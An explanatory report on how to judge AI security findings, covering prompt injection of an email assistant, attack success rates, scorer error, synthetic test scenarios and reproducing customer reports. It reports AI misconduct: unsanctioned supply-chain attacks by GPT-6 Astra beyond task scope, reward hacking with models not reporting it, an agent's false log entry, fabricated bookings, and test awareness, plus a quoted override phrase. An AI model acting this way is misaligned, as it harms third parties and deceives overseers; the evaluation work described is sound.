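# Evidence standards for AI security findings: synthetic scenarios, reproduced findings and negative results

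## What a security finding about an AI system claims

An AI security assessment is a structured attempt to learn how well a system containing an AI model withstands attack and misuse. The practice comes from ordinary computer security. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three methods: testing a system under specified conditions to compare its actual and expected behavior, examining its documents and settings, and interviewing the people around it. For AI systems, much of the testing is called red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives a working definition of red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation.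 The paper adds that the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of such tests, or on the criteria for judging them.

The organisation that builds or runs a system usually orders the assessment, and may use its own staff or hire outsiders. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's internal red team, formed in 2018, had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Developers of the largest models also bring in independent evaluators, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) draws on tests by the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo and by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The results go to people such as the chief information security officer, or to the product team that has to devise a fix. These readers must use tests they did not run to decide whether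 to repair, restrict or release a system, so their decisions depend heavily on exactly what the written finding claims.

Suppose an email assistant can read a user's incoming mail and send files. A customer reports that text hidden in a message made the assistant forward a document to an outsider. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which hidden text in a scammer's email tells a mail-summarising assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show the user a malicious link. Such attacks work because language models often fail to separate instructions from data.

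### The parts of a finding

A finding is a recorded claim that a particular system, in a stated configuration, behaved in a way that breaks a security expectation. Official US usage is broader, since NIST's glossary entry for *assessment findings* covers both "satisfied" and "other than satisfied" results, so a control that works properly also produces a finding. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" for conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a safety or security policy, and "incident" for a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a violation. For example, an assistant's readiness to obey hidden text is a flaw, the written claim about that behaviour is a finding, and a customer's document actually leaving the mailbox as a result is an incident.

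That claim has six parts. The customer's report, as it first arrives, probably contains two of them.

- **System and version:** the product, and the model behind it on that day.
- **Configuration:** the settings, permissions and instructions in force, for instance whether the assistant asks the user before it sends a file.
- **Assumed attacker:** a stranger who can send mail, or a colleague with access to shared folders.
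- **Procedure:** the steps that led to the failure, including the exact hidden text.
- **Observed behaviour:** the assistant forwarded the document.
- **Consequence:** what the attacker gained, which differs a good deal between a lunch menu and an unsigned contract.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use a similar scheme with one more element, the weakness that makes the attack possible. Keeping the weakness separate from the observed behaviour is useful because an assessor can see in a mail log that a file was sent and still not know why.

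Reports most often leave out the first two parts. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location. Most forms either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. The same model may be available through a website, an API and other companies' products, each with a different harness, OpenAI's term for the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that let a model carry out a task. OpenAI counts the harness as part of the configuration.

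Findings also differ in origin. A synthetic scenario is a test situation that the assessor builds with invented users, data or tools, such as a dummy mailbox containing a fake contract. A customer finding is a failure reported from a system that a customer runs. A failure from either source becomes a reproduced finding once someone makes it happen again under recorded conditions. How closely a synthetic scenario resembles a real system is a separate and large problem.

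### Why confirmation is harder than for ordinary software

Conventional security testers routinely confirm their findings. Scarfone and colleagues tell assessors to validate the output of automated scanners, because scanners raise false alarms. They prefer manual inspection to a second scanner, which may repeat the first one's mistakes. An assessor who has confirmed an ordinary vulnerability can usually reproduce the failure by giving the same input to the same version of the software.

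Most AI models choose their words partly by chance, so the same message can trigger the failure one time and not the next. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt elicits a harmful response once, we still don't know how often it would do so again or why it worked. They contrast this with traditional vulnerabilities, which are usually reproducible and explainable. Their point is about harmful content, but it also applies to the email assistant.

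The developer of a hosted model can also replace it, or adjust a filter in front of it, between the customer's report and the assessor's first attempt to reproduce the event. If that attempt fails, the assessor may have been unlucky, an update may have removed the flaw, or the customer may have misread the event, and nobody can tell which without a version number.

Scoring is a third difficulty, because large test runs produce more output than people can read. Assessors often use another model to judge whether each attack succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this works for simple questions, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but less well in specialised fields, including cybersecurity. The email assistant is easier to score because a mail log shows whether a file was sent, but whether the user would have approved the transfer is again a matter of judgement.

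A model can invent a convincing patient file, and an outsider who sees only the text cannot tell whether it was invented or leaked. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting to OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, that ChatGPT had shown him what looked like a stranger's medical records. Reviewers closed the report as "Not reproducible". OpenAI later reopened it, gave it the top priority rating and paid $2,000. The company said an internal review had validated an underlying technical issue that occurred only in narrow conditions. Uzonyi maintains that the records were real, but OpenAI did not confirm that they belonged to another user.

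### Existence, rate and comparison

Assessment reports often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is existence, meaning that the failure can happen. One well-documented case is enough to support this claim, and the customer's account, if it holds up, supports only this one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) accepts red teaming of this kind as an "existence proof" that is valuable even without counting failures.

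A rate claim is about how often the failure happens. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a human or machine judge counts as successful. This rate means little unless the assessor states what counts as success, which attacks are included and what conditions they ran under. The unit of counting also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues note that published rates are typically shares of attack *goals* achieved, with several tries allowed per goal. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and tries are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works once in a hundred tries therefore scores about 98% if the assessor allows 392 tries per goal and counts the goal as achieved when any of them succeeds.

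Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for a rival attack. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the first rate was based on the best of 392 responses per goal and the second on a single response. The two rates measure different things, so the gap between them cannot establish which attack is better.

Some organisations accept only attacks that succeed at a minimum rate. OpenAI (2026) requires that an attack in which planted text hijacks a user's agent be reproducible at least 50% of the time to qualify for its Safety Bug Bounty. This is a sensible way to limit the number of reports to review, but a poor way to judge how dangerous an attack is. A hidden message that works one time in twenty falls far below the threshold, yet an attacker who sends 100 of them, each with an independent chance of working, has a more than 99% chance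 of succeeding at least once.

The most demanding claim is a comparison, such as that system A is safer than system B, or that this month's version is safer than last month's. It requires the same counting method and the same judge error rates for both systems. If attacks truly succeed at a rate α, and the judge recognises a share *TPR* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *FPR* of failures, the reported success rate will average *TPR* × α + *FPR* × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported success rate is 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of real successes on A and 90% on B, and wrongly flags 16% of failures on A and 30% on B. The difference in reported rates comes entirely from the judge's errors, so it is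 no reason to choose A.

### OpenAI's three claim types

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance instead starts from what the evaluator wants to show and matches each aim with a test set-up.

| Claim type | Set-up that OpenAI recommends | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability elicitation: can the model plausibly do this? | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Existence |
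| Safeguard performance: how well do the protections hold? | The strongest credible attack for the assumed attacker, within a defined budget | Existence or rate, depending on whether one breach is enough |
| Comparison: how do models differ under equivalent conditions? | Fixed tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | Comparison |

The main addition to a security claim is how much effort the tester made. A success shows that something is possible, but a failure may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. OpenAI cites AISI's tests on simulated networks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Results were still improving at the highest budget, so the scores are lower bounds. In safeguard testing, AISI's experts found an attack pattern that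 got past GPT-5.5's protections on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, and they built a custom harness to carry the pattern from one turn to the next. A test with plain prompts would have supported a claim only about plain prompts. OpenAI also warns that testing with an unrealistically large budget can make a problem look more likely or more serious than it is.

The relevant type of claim for the email assistant is safeguard performance, since the assistant is built to send files and nobody doubts that it can. OpenAI explicitly excludes claims about misalignment and propensity, which concern what a model tends to do of its own accord. A report that the assistant had sent out a document when the mailbox contained no hidden text would therefore fall outside the scheme. The scheme is still a proposal from a company whose own models are under test, but its basic demand, that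 evaluators state the claim before they report the number, is hard to dispute.

### Four meanings of "failed test"

Suppose the assessor sends the customer's message to the assistant again, no document goes out, and the assessor tells a colleague that the test failed. That could mean several things. A software engineer, for whom a test fails when the program misbehaves, would conclude that the assistant had sent a document.

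If the message arrived, the assistant read it, and the assistant had permission to send files, the outcome is a negative result, or null result, meaning that a sound test for a failure did not find one. If the mail tool had crashed, the test was invalid because it could not have detected the failure. Scarfone and colleagues mention a similar problem in network security, where a firewall can block part of a scanner's traffic and keep the scanner from detecting certain vulnerabilities.

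Invalid tests can also make an attacker look more capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Whether a test is valid depends on the question it is meant to answer. If a spam filter deletes the hostile message before the assistant sees it, the test is invalid as a test of the model, but it may still be a good negative result for the whole product, including the filter.

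A result is inconclusive when the test ran but cannot distinguish between the competing explanations, as when the assistant ignores the message and the developer turns out to have updated the model the night before. An unfavourable result hurts the interests of whoever would publish it, whether or not the attack worked. For example, a successful attack is unfavourable to the assistant's vendor, and a failed attack is unfavourable to a researcher who has announced a powerful new technique.

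A coverage gap is a part of the system, a type of attacker or a condition of use that the assessment did not test, so there is no result for it. Some gaps are deliberate. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database that its owner considers too critical to touch, and they want the assessment plan to list it as excluded. Other gaps come from habit, such as the tendency to test mostly in English that Majumdar and colleagues report.

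All of this belongs in the assessment record, the lasting document of what the assessors tested, how they tested it, what happened, and what they left out. The nearest official term is NIST's *control assessment report*, which covers the results of an assessment and recommendations for correcting deficiencies. In practice, the deficiencies get most of the attention. A document that lists only those omits the hostile message that an assessor sent thirty times without effect and the attachments that nobody tried.

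## What synthetic test scenarios can and cannot show

Few customers would let an assessor send hostile mail to a live mailbox, so testing whether hidden text can make the email assistant leak a contract usually requires a synthetic scenario. Much of the published evidence about AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) comes from such scenarios. They give the assessor more control than any customer report can, but their results apply to the real system only to the extent that the scenario resembles it.

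### How an assessor builds a scenario

The assessor begins with a threat, such as a stranger who sends email to steal a contract. They then set up an environment in which the model can act, with a mailbox, some files and perhaps a simulated user who answers questions. They plant the attack there, write a rule that defines success, and choose a human or machine scorer to apply the rule to each run.

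*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes wanted to know whether agents leak sensitive data during routine office work, so their scenarios have no attacker. In one scenario, an agent working for an employee of an invented company has to schedule a meeting with an outside firm and send all attendees a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that previous meeting include a remark that the company may sue the firm, which the agent could leak in the summary.

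The success rule has seven yes/no criteria, such as whether any email to the outside firm contained the remark. The scorer is another language model, which reads the record of every step, including the exact text that the agent passed to the email tool. The same model, given different instructions, also plays the user.

The institutes tried to make the tests realistic. They connected the agents to tools through an interface that commercial services also use, left irrelevant files in the folders and set timestamps to match the scenario. Most of the tools were local copies that could not do damage outside the test. The workplace chat service Slack was too hard to imitate, so they used a real Slack workspace.

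In some runs, nothing could leak. If the agent never sends the summary, for example, nobody can tell whether it would have left out the remark. Counting such criteria as safe would have given a perfect safety score to an agent that couldn't send an email, so the institutes marked them "NA", excluded them from the safety percentages and reported how many there were.

### What a field report cannot offer

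The most basic advantage of a synthetic scenario is that testers know how many attempts were made. A customer who reports that the assistant leaked a contract one morning has no reason to count the mornings when it didn't. Baek and colleagues ran 12 scenarios ten times with each of three models on two separately built test systems, for a total of 720 runs. They could therefore report that between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of scenarios and the test system.

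Synthetic scenarios also allow controlled comparison. The assessor can give two models the same mailbox, or give one model the same mailbox twice and change only the instruction about asking before it sends a file. In a live system, the model, its users and the incoming mail may all change at once, so a drop in leaks could come from any of them.

A test run also usually leaves a fuller record than a real incident. In one of the Singapore institute's scenarios, an agent handling a refund told the customer that the company had flagged him internally as a critical risk. It then wrote in its log that it had handled the request "without revealing internal risk flags". In a real case, a complaint from the customer might have revealed the disclosure, but the false report would have stayed in the agent's log.

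Finally, synthetic scenarios let an assessor put a model in a rare or dangerous situation before anyone gets hurt. UK AISI had a practical reason to value this. It disclosed that in one of its own cyber evaluations in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

### Test prompts and real prompts

A test's failure rate applies to the inputs that the assessor chose. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how far such inputs differ from ordinary use by comparing two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. It measures similarity both by the words in the prompts and by numerical representations of their meaning produced by a neural network.

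The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to each other on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. On other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so running both does not amount to sampling real use.

This is less damning than it looks, because people mostly ask chatbots for ordinary things, and a benchmark of attacks should differ from ordinary requests. Kaur acknowledges that her comparison shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic, but does not measure how far they are from real attacks. They could be very close. To find out, researchers would need a large collection of real hostile prompts. Kaur knows of no public one, and she considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

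Her logical argument matters more than the similarity figures. Suppose the email assistant fails only on one type of message, which makes up one in 10,000 test messages but nine in ten of the hostile messages that reach the customer. It will pass almost the entire test and still fail against most real attacks. A test can also make the assistant look worse than it is, if the assessor fills it with a trick that real attackers never use. A test result therefore applies to real use only if there is some reason to think the test messages resemble the real ones. An assessor could provide that reason by drawing test messages from hostile mail that the customer's filters have already caught.

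Even a good sample of today's attacks may not show how secure a model is, because a model can learn to refuse a particular wording without avoiding the underlying harm. Kaur therefore wants evaluators to report how results change when they reword a request, and how the model performs on types of attack that they held back from the main test.

### When the model notices, and when the simulation breaks

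An agent may behave differently if it suspects that its environment is fake. Baek and colleagues found explicit signs of this suspicion in only one of their 12 scenarios, a flight booking on a mock travel website. When the site rejected a card, one agent concluded that it was on a demo site and looked for a test payment button. In another run, the booking page would not open, so the agent reasoned that "this is a demo/test environment", made up the reservation details and added the flights to the calendar.

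Both agents became less careful, but suspicion could equally make a model more careful, if it behaves well because it expects someone to check. An assessor who sees signs of suspicion therefore cannot tell from those signs alone whether to adjust the failure rate up or down. A lack of explicit signs is also only weak evidence that a model was not suspicious, because Baek and colleagues looked for statements in the agents' recorded reasoning, and a model could act on a suspicion that it never states.

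Hiding a test from a capable agent is hard. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Although the institute had taken some countermeasures, the agent identified the platform's owner and one of the human operators, and pieced together a partial history of the institute's research.

Training can also make results harder to interpret, because a model may do well in a scenario that resembles its training and badly elsewhere. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests the company had built after training. In the revision, OpenAI also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and tells readers to weigh that absence against the findings on evaluation awareness.

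Simulated users can introduce errors of their own. In the flight-booking scenario, an agent said it could not find the confirmed itinerary, and the simulated user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price. In another run, the simulated user offered to book the flight itself, which ended the test before the agent had handled the sensitive data. In around 5% of the Singapore institute's runs, the simulated user took on the role of assistant and tried to help the agent. These runs mostly recovered after a few turns, and the institutes saw no effect on the scores. Giving the simulated user more facts about its situation led it to make up fewer details.

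The technical environment can also make a task harder or easier than the assessor intended. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, published in July 2025, covers a cybersecurity test in which two models ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, but the measured success rates may have been too low. A fault made the task easier in Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI built for later models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router let a model reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that should have blocked its access.

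### Scorer error

The joint exercise also found frequent disagreement between automated and human scoring. Participants from eight countries and the European Commission tested agents for leaks of sensitive information and for fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two language models judged the runs, and human annotators checked them. One model disagreed with the annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%.

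For most languages, the automated judges were more lenient than the humans because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. In a security test, such leniency hides failures. The disagreement is also large enough to complicate comparisons between agents. The two tested agents' highest pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%, a gap of 22 points. Where scorers disagree on about that share of cases, the choice of scorer could matter as much as the choice of agent. UK AISI concluded that such judges can indicate a direction but cannot yet reliably replace human evaluators of agents.

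Baek and colleagues found much better agreement a year later. In a sample of 10% of the runs, their judge matched human reviewers on 99.3% of criteria in the Singapore runs and 95.6% in the Korean ones. They attribute this to the narrow, factual wording of the criteria. A judge can check "No API keys were disclosed in any email" by looking at the emails, but to check "No sensitive information was disclosed" it must first decide what counts as sensitive.

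Agreement looks higher when it is measured per criterion than per run, though. In the Singapore sample, the judge and the reviewers disagreed on three of 408 criteria, but those disagreements affected 8.3% of the sampled runs. An assessor who calls a run safe only if it meets every criterion should use the figure for whole runs.

In some of the remaining disputes, the judge and the human reviewer agreed on the facts but scored them differently. One agent had to summarise a set of software issues and remove the sensitive data, but it read only the titles. The judge scored this as safe handling and described the agent's restraint as an effective protective measure. The human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never seen the sensitive data and so had not shown that it could protect them. In the terms of the previous section, the judge recorded a negative result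 for an invalid test.

A scorer that relies on the final outcome can also be wrong, as when reward hacking inflated METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. Every model that UK AISI examined for such cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably report it when asked. Scoring from the full record of actions helps, but only if someone has decided beforehand which shortcuts are not allowed.

### Success rates that do not compare

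Scorer errors and different numbers of tries per goal can each produce a false ranking, as the examples from Chouldechova and colleagues in the previous section showed. Chouldechova and colleagues also give two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each reported rate must validly measure its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial in which more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one. That result would not show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

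They also want evaluators to state the proportion of each attack goal in a test, and what information and resources the attacker has. Suppose the email assistant's vendor reports a 2% attack success rate and an outside tester reports 40%. The vendor may have sent each of a thousand old attack texts once, while the outside tester let an expert revise each message until it worked. Both figures can be correct because they measure success under different attack conditions.

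A definition of success can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine an evaluator who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". The scorer would apply this definition without error, but the success rate would not measure safety.

Published figures often leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%) had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users would want to know the share of harmful responses, since responses are what they receive. If a prompt counted as soon as one response was harmful, that share could be anywhere between 0.2% and 1.2%.

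The Singapore and Korean institutes show how much can change even when evaluators try to agree. They used the same scenarios, the same three agent models, the same judge model and the same criteria, but each built its own test system. These are the shares of correctness criteria that the models met in the six scenarios from the Korean institute:

| Agent model | Singapore's test system | Korea's test system |
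|---|---|---|
| A | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| B | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| C | 89.7% | 74.2% |

Model A ranked last on one system and first on the other. The two systems differed in how the simulated user reached the agent and in how long a run could last, and some tools were live on one but imitations on the other. Singapore also excluded 17 unfinished runs from these figures, eight of them by Model C, while Korea had none to exclude. Baek and colleagues treat the variation as a sign that results are hard to reproduce on independently built systems.

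Model B met the highest share of safety criteria on both systems and in both sets of scenarios, so a buyer who cares about leaks has a reasonable case for preferring it. The accuracy rankings differed between the two institutes, and a buyer who chose the most accurate model from one institute's figures could have chosen the least accurate in the other's.

### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

A test that UK AISI published in September 2026 illustrates most of these problems. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, the institute gave the model simulated security tasks and recorded whether it carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems depend on. Nobody had asked for such attacks, and the software was outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that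 GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) treats the model itself as the threat and tests whether it acts beyond its authority. Another model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated almost all of the environment, including the responses that Astra's tools would have returned. If Astra spotted a mistake in the simulation, Opus 5 could go back and correct it. After earlier tests, the researchers adjusted Opus 5's instructions so that it would do this more often.

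Most runs began in the middle of a task, with a simulated summary of the work Astra had supposedly done so far. Agents rely on such summaries when a long task exceeds the amount of text they can handle at once. Starting midway saved the researchers from running the whole task each time and let them control what the model knew when it faced the decision. They argue that this setup is realistic because most long agent tasks involve summaries and because one played a part in the institute's own July incident. They also tested scenarios without summaries.

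The design provides good evidence that unrequested attacks can occur, since Astra carried out complete ones under these conditions. The model might simply have misunderstood the limits of its task, so the institute also tried clearer instructions, which confined the work to a list of local components. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets, so ambiguous instructions may explain some of the attacks but not all of them.

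The comparison between models is also informative. Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's, though part of the gap may reflect how Astra reacts to a vague answer. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never received the reply. Repeating the test with a plain "no" as the reply would show how much of the gap this explains.

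How reliable the gap is also depends on how many different situations the percentages come from, because runs that begin from the same summary tend to resemble each other. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per situation and ρ is the correlation between them. If the correlation is 0.1, a hundred runs from ten situations carry about as much information as 53 independent runs.

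The 29.2% figure is the rate at which Astra attacked outside software in the simulation, and it does not estimate the rate in normal use. The researchers wrote most of the starting points to bring the model to a particular kind of decision. Nobody has measured how often real tasks reach such a point. If one in a thousand did, and the model then behaved as it did in the simulation, it would attack in about three tasks in 10,000. The institute had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI normally uses to block this activity, so the result describes the model without the protection it has in the product customers use.

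UK AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, because Astra may have acted differently after spotting signs that its surroundings were artificial. Correcting the mistakes that Astra pointed out removes some of those signs, but not the ones it noticed and didn't mention. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute considers it "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. The evidence supports that cautious wording and justifies tighter monitoring of agents with internet access, but it is not enough to forecast how many attacks to expect.

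### Do synthetic results predict real ones?

Developers of bug-finding tools have long planted bugs in ordinary software to see which tools find them. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Joshua Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers, which look for bugs by feeding a program large amounts of altered input, on 20 targets for more than 80 years of computing time. The fuzzers found planted bugs but none of the 50 documented natural bugs in the same collection, so a high score on planted bugs did not indicate success with natural ones for these fuzzers. The planted bugs tended to be closer to the parts of the program that fuzzers reach easily.

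Newer tools have done better. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones. So systems that are good at finding planted bugs can find real ones too. But the contest gives a detection rate only for planted bugs, because nobody knows how many real ones the code contained.

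Tests of AI models as attackers show a similar gap between small, predefined tasks and larger targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 100% on individual tasks in both network attack simulation and vulnerability research, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular found no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets.

Scores on the small tasks also put the two models in the right order but badly understate the gap between them on Zero Energy. An earlier UK AISI network had a deliberately planted route to compromise, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes. Zero Energy has no such route and has stronger security controls. Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while Sol never solved it.

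Leaving out the planted route makes the test less artificial, because the designer no longer decides in advance how an attacker should get in, but the simulated network still differs from a real one. Help Net Security reports that it had no human defenders, cloud services or real users, and that the institute had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons. These differences, together with the faulty router, may explain why one evaluator reported success against a hardened network while another reported none against fully hardened targets. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the test could understate the risk to a poorly defended company.

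Some critics object to how researchers interpret contrived scenarios, even realistic ones. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers read human traits into the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory to test. They urge researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

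Defenders of such scenarios can answer that an existence claim needs only one sound case, and that a contrived situation is an easy way to find one. Better design answers another part of the criticism. The Astra study counts outcomes, includes two other models for comparison and varies the instructions, so it offers much more than an anecdote. The warning about human traits still applies, however, because a completion rate shows what a model did but not why. UK AISI's later *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined why models in simulated challenges had *not* gone through with an attack, and found a mixture of stated reasons. Some models described the attack as out of scope or harmful, others cited practical obstacles, and some transcripts were hard to interpret. The difference matters for any prediction, because a model that holds back only because of an obstacle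 may go ahead when the obstacle is gone.

That investigation also allows a rare comparison between a simulation and a real event. In the July incident, 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the simulations, most of the models tested sometimes attacked an outside target, and Mythos 5 did so most often. The agreement is encouraging, although one model's rate may be too low because it kept running out of room for text. But the researchers already knew about the incident, so they have shown only that a simulation can reproduce a past failure, which is easier than predicting a new one. UK AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question.

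## What reproducing a customer's finding establishes

A customer's report has an advantage over any simulation because no assessor created the situation. It is weaker in other ways, because the customer saw the outcome, perhaps a contract in the sent folder, but probably never saw the hidden text and does not know which model version was running. Reproducing the failure takes several steps, each of which removes a different reason for doubt.

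### Preserving and repeating the event

The assessor first saves whatever might disappear. For the email assistant, this includes the original message, the mail log, the record of the assistant's actions, the user's settings, and the model version and date. Kaplan (2026), in *Agentic AI Pen Testing*, recommends keeping screenshots or video, each request with its response, details of the environment, and a record of who has handled this evidence. Kaplan runs Synack, which sells testing with human checks, so he has a commercial interest in thorough validation, but an assessor can follow this advice without hiring anyone.

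The logs alone may show whether the finding is a misunderstanding, for example because the user forwarded the contract herself or the assistant wrote an email but never sent it. Kaplan accepts a finding only if there is a verifiable change in the system, such as access to data or a change in privileges. He warns against relying on weaker signals, such as a visit to a canary URL (a decoy link that records when it is opened). A visit shows that a path to the link exists, but not that an attacker could exploit that path.

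Next, the assessor sends the same message to the same version with the same settings. If the assistant sends the contract again, the saved conditions are enough to cause the original event, and it was not a one-off. Those conditions include things a customer would not think to mention, such as earlier messages in the thread, or a box the user ticked months ago that lets the assistant send files without asking.

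### Six failures in twenty runs

Suppose the assessor runs the test 20 times and the assistant forwards the contract in six of them. The failure clearly exists, but its rate is uncertain. The observed rate is 30%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. Six or more failures would occur about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 12%, as would six or fewer if it were 54%.

A flaw that appears in only some runs is easy to miss. If it appears in 30% of runs, a single rerun will miss it 70% of the time. An assessor who always dismisses a finding after five clean, independent reruns will dismiss about 17% of the real flaws that appear at this rate (0.7^5). If a flaw appears in only 5% of runs, twenty reruns will all miss it 36% of the time (0.95^20).

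"Could not reproduce" means only that the assessor did not see the failure in a certain number of runs under certain conditions, so the finding may still be true. For example, OpenAI first closed Uzonyi's report about medical records and later paid for it.

Twenty clean reruns are good evidence against a flaw that occurs 30% of the time, provided that the assessor has recreated the right conditions, because the chance of missing such a flaw in all twenty would be less than one in a thousand. They are poor evidence against a rare flaw.

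These calculations also assume that the runs are independent. They may not be if the assistant stores information from earlier conversations, since it could respond to the twentieth copy of a message differently from the first.

### From a clean state to a retest

To rerun the test from a clean state, the assessor creates a new account with an empty memory, fresh copies of the files and no permissions left over from earlier work. If the failure recurs, it did not depend on anything the customer or the assessor had left behind. If it does not recur, the report may still be right. For example, the customer's assistant may have stored a note saying that outside lawyers should always receive contracts, and the hidden text may have worked only because of that note. The assessor can restore the stored items one by one until the failure returns.

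Someone else should then repeat the test. A colleague who works only from the written instructions will discover any step the first assessor forgot to write down. Kaplan asks for a second person or a second set of tools. Using different tools can reveal errors caused by the first set. If the first assessor's test script automatically approves every request to send a file, the assistant will seem to leak files without permission, and a colleague who uses the same script will get the same wrong result.

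To find the cause, the assessor removes parts of the situation. The most important comparison is with the same email without the hidden text. Suppose the assistant sends the contract in six of 20 runs with the text and none of 20 without it. If the text made no difference, a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Five runs without the text would not be enough, because even if the rate were still 30%, there would be a 17% chance that the assistant sent the contract in none of them.

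A failure may also need two conditions at once. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that a vulnerability in a complex AI system is likely to come from how the model and the surrounding software depend on each other. Suppose the assistant leaks the contract only when the hidden text is present and the user has also turned off the confirmation request. Removing either condition stops the leak, so an assessor who removed only one could wrongly report it as the whole cause.

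The search for a failure's cause often ends at a faulty line of code in ordinary software, but with an AI model, whose failures often go unexplained, it usually ends at a list of conditions under which the failure occurs. The developer can still use the list to see what to change, and it may show that three customers who reported a leaked contract, a leaked invoice and a leaked calendar all encountered the same flaw.

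After the developer makes a fix, the assessor sends the original message to the corrected version. If the old failure rate was 30%, nine clean runs are enough to reduce the chance of missing an unchanged flaw to below 5%. But the first 20 runs were also compatible with a rate of 12%, which would require 24 clean runs. The assessor must also check that the assistant can still send files when the user asks.

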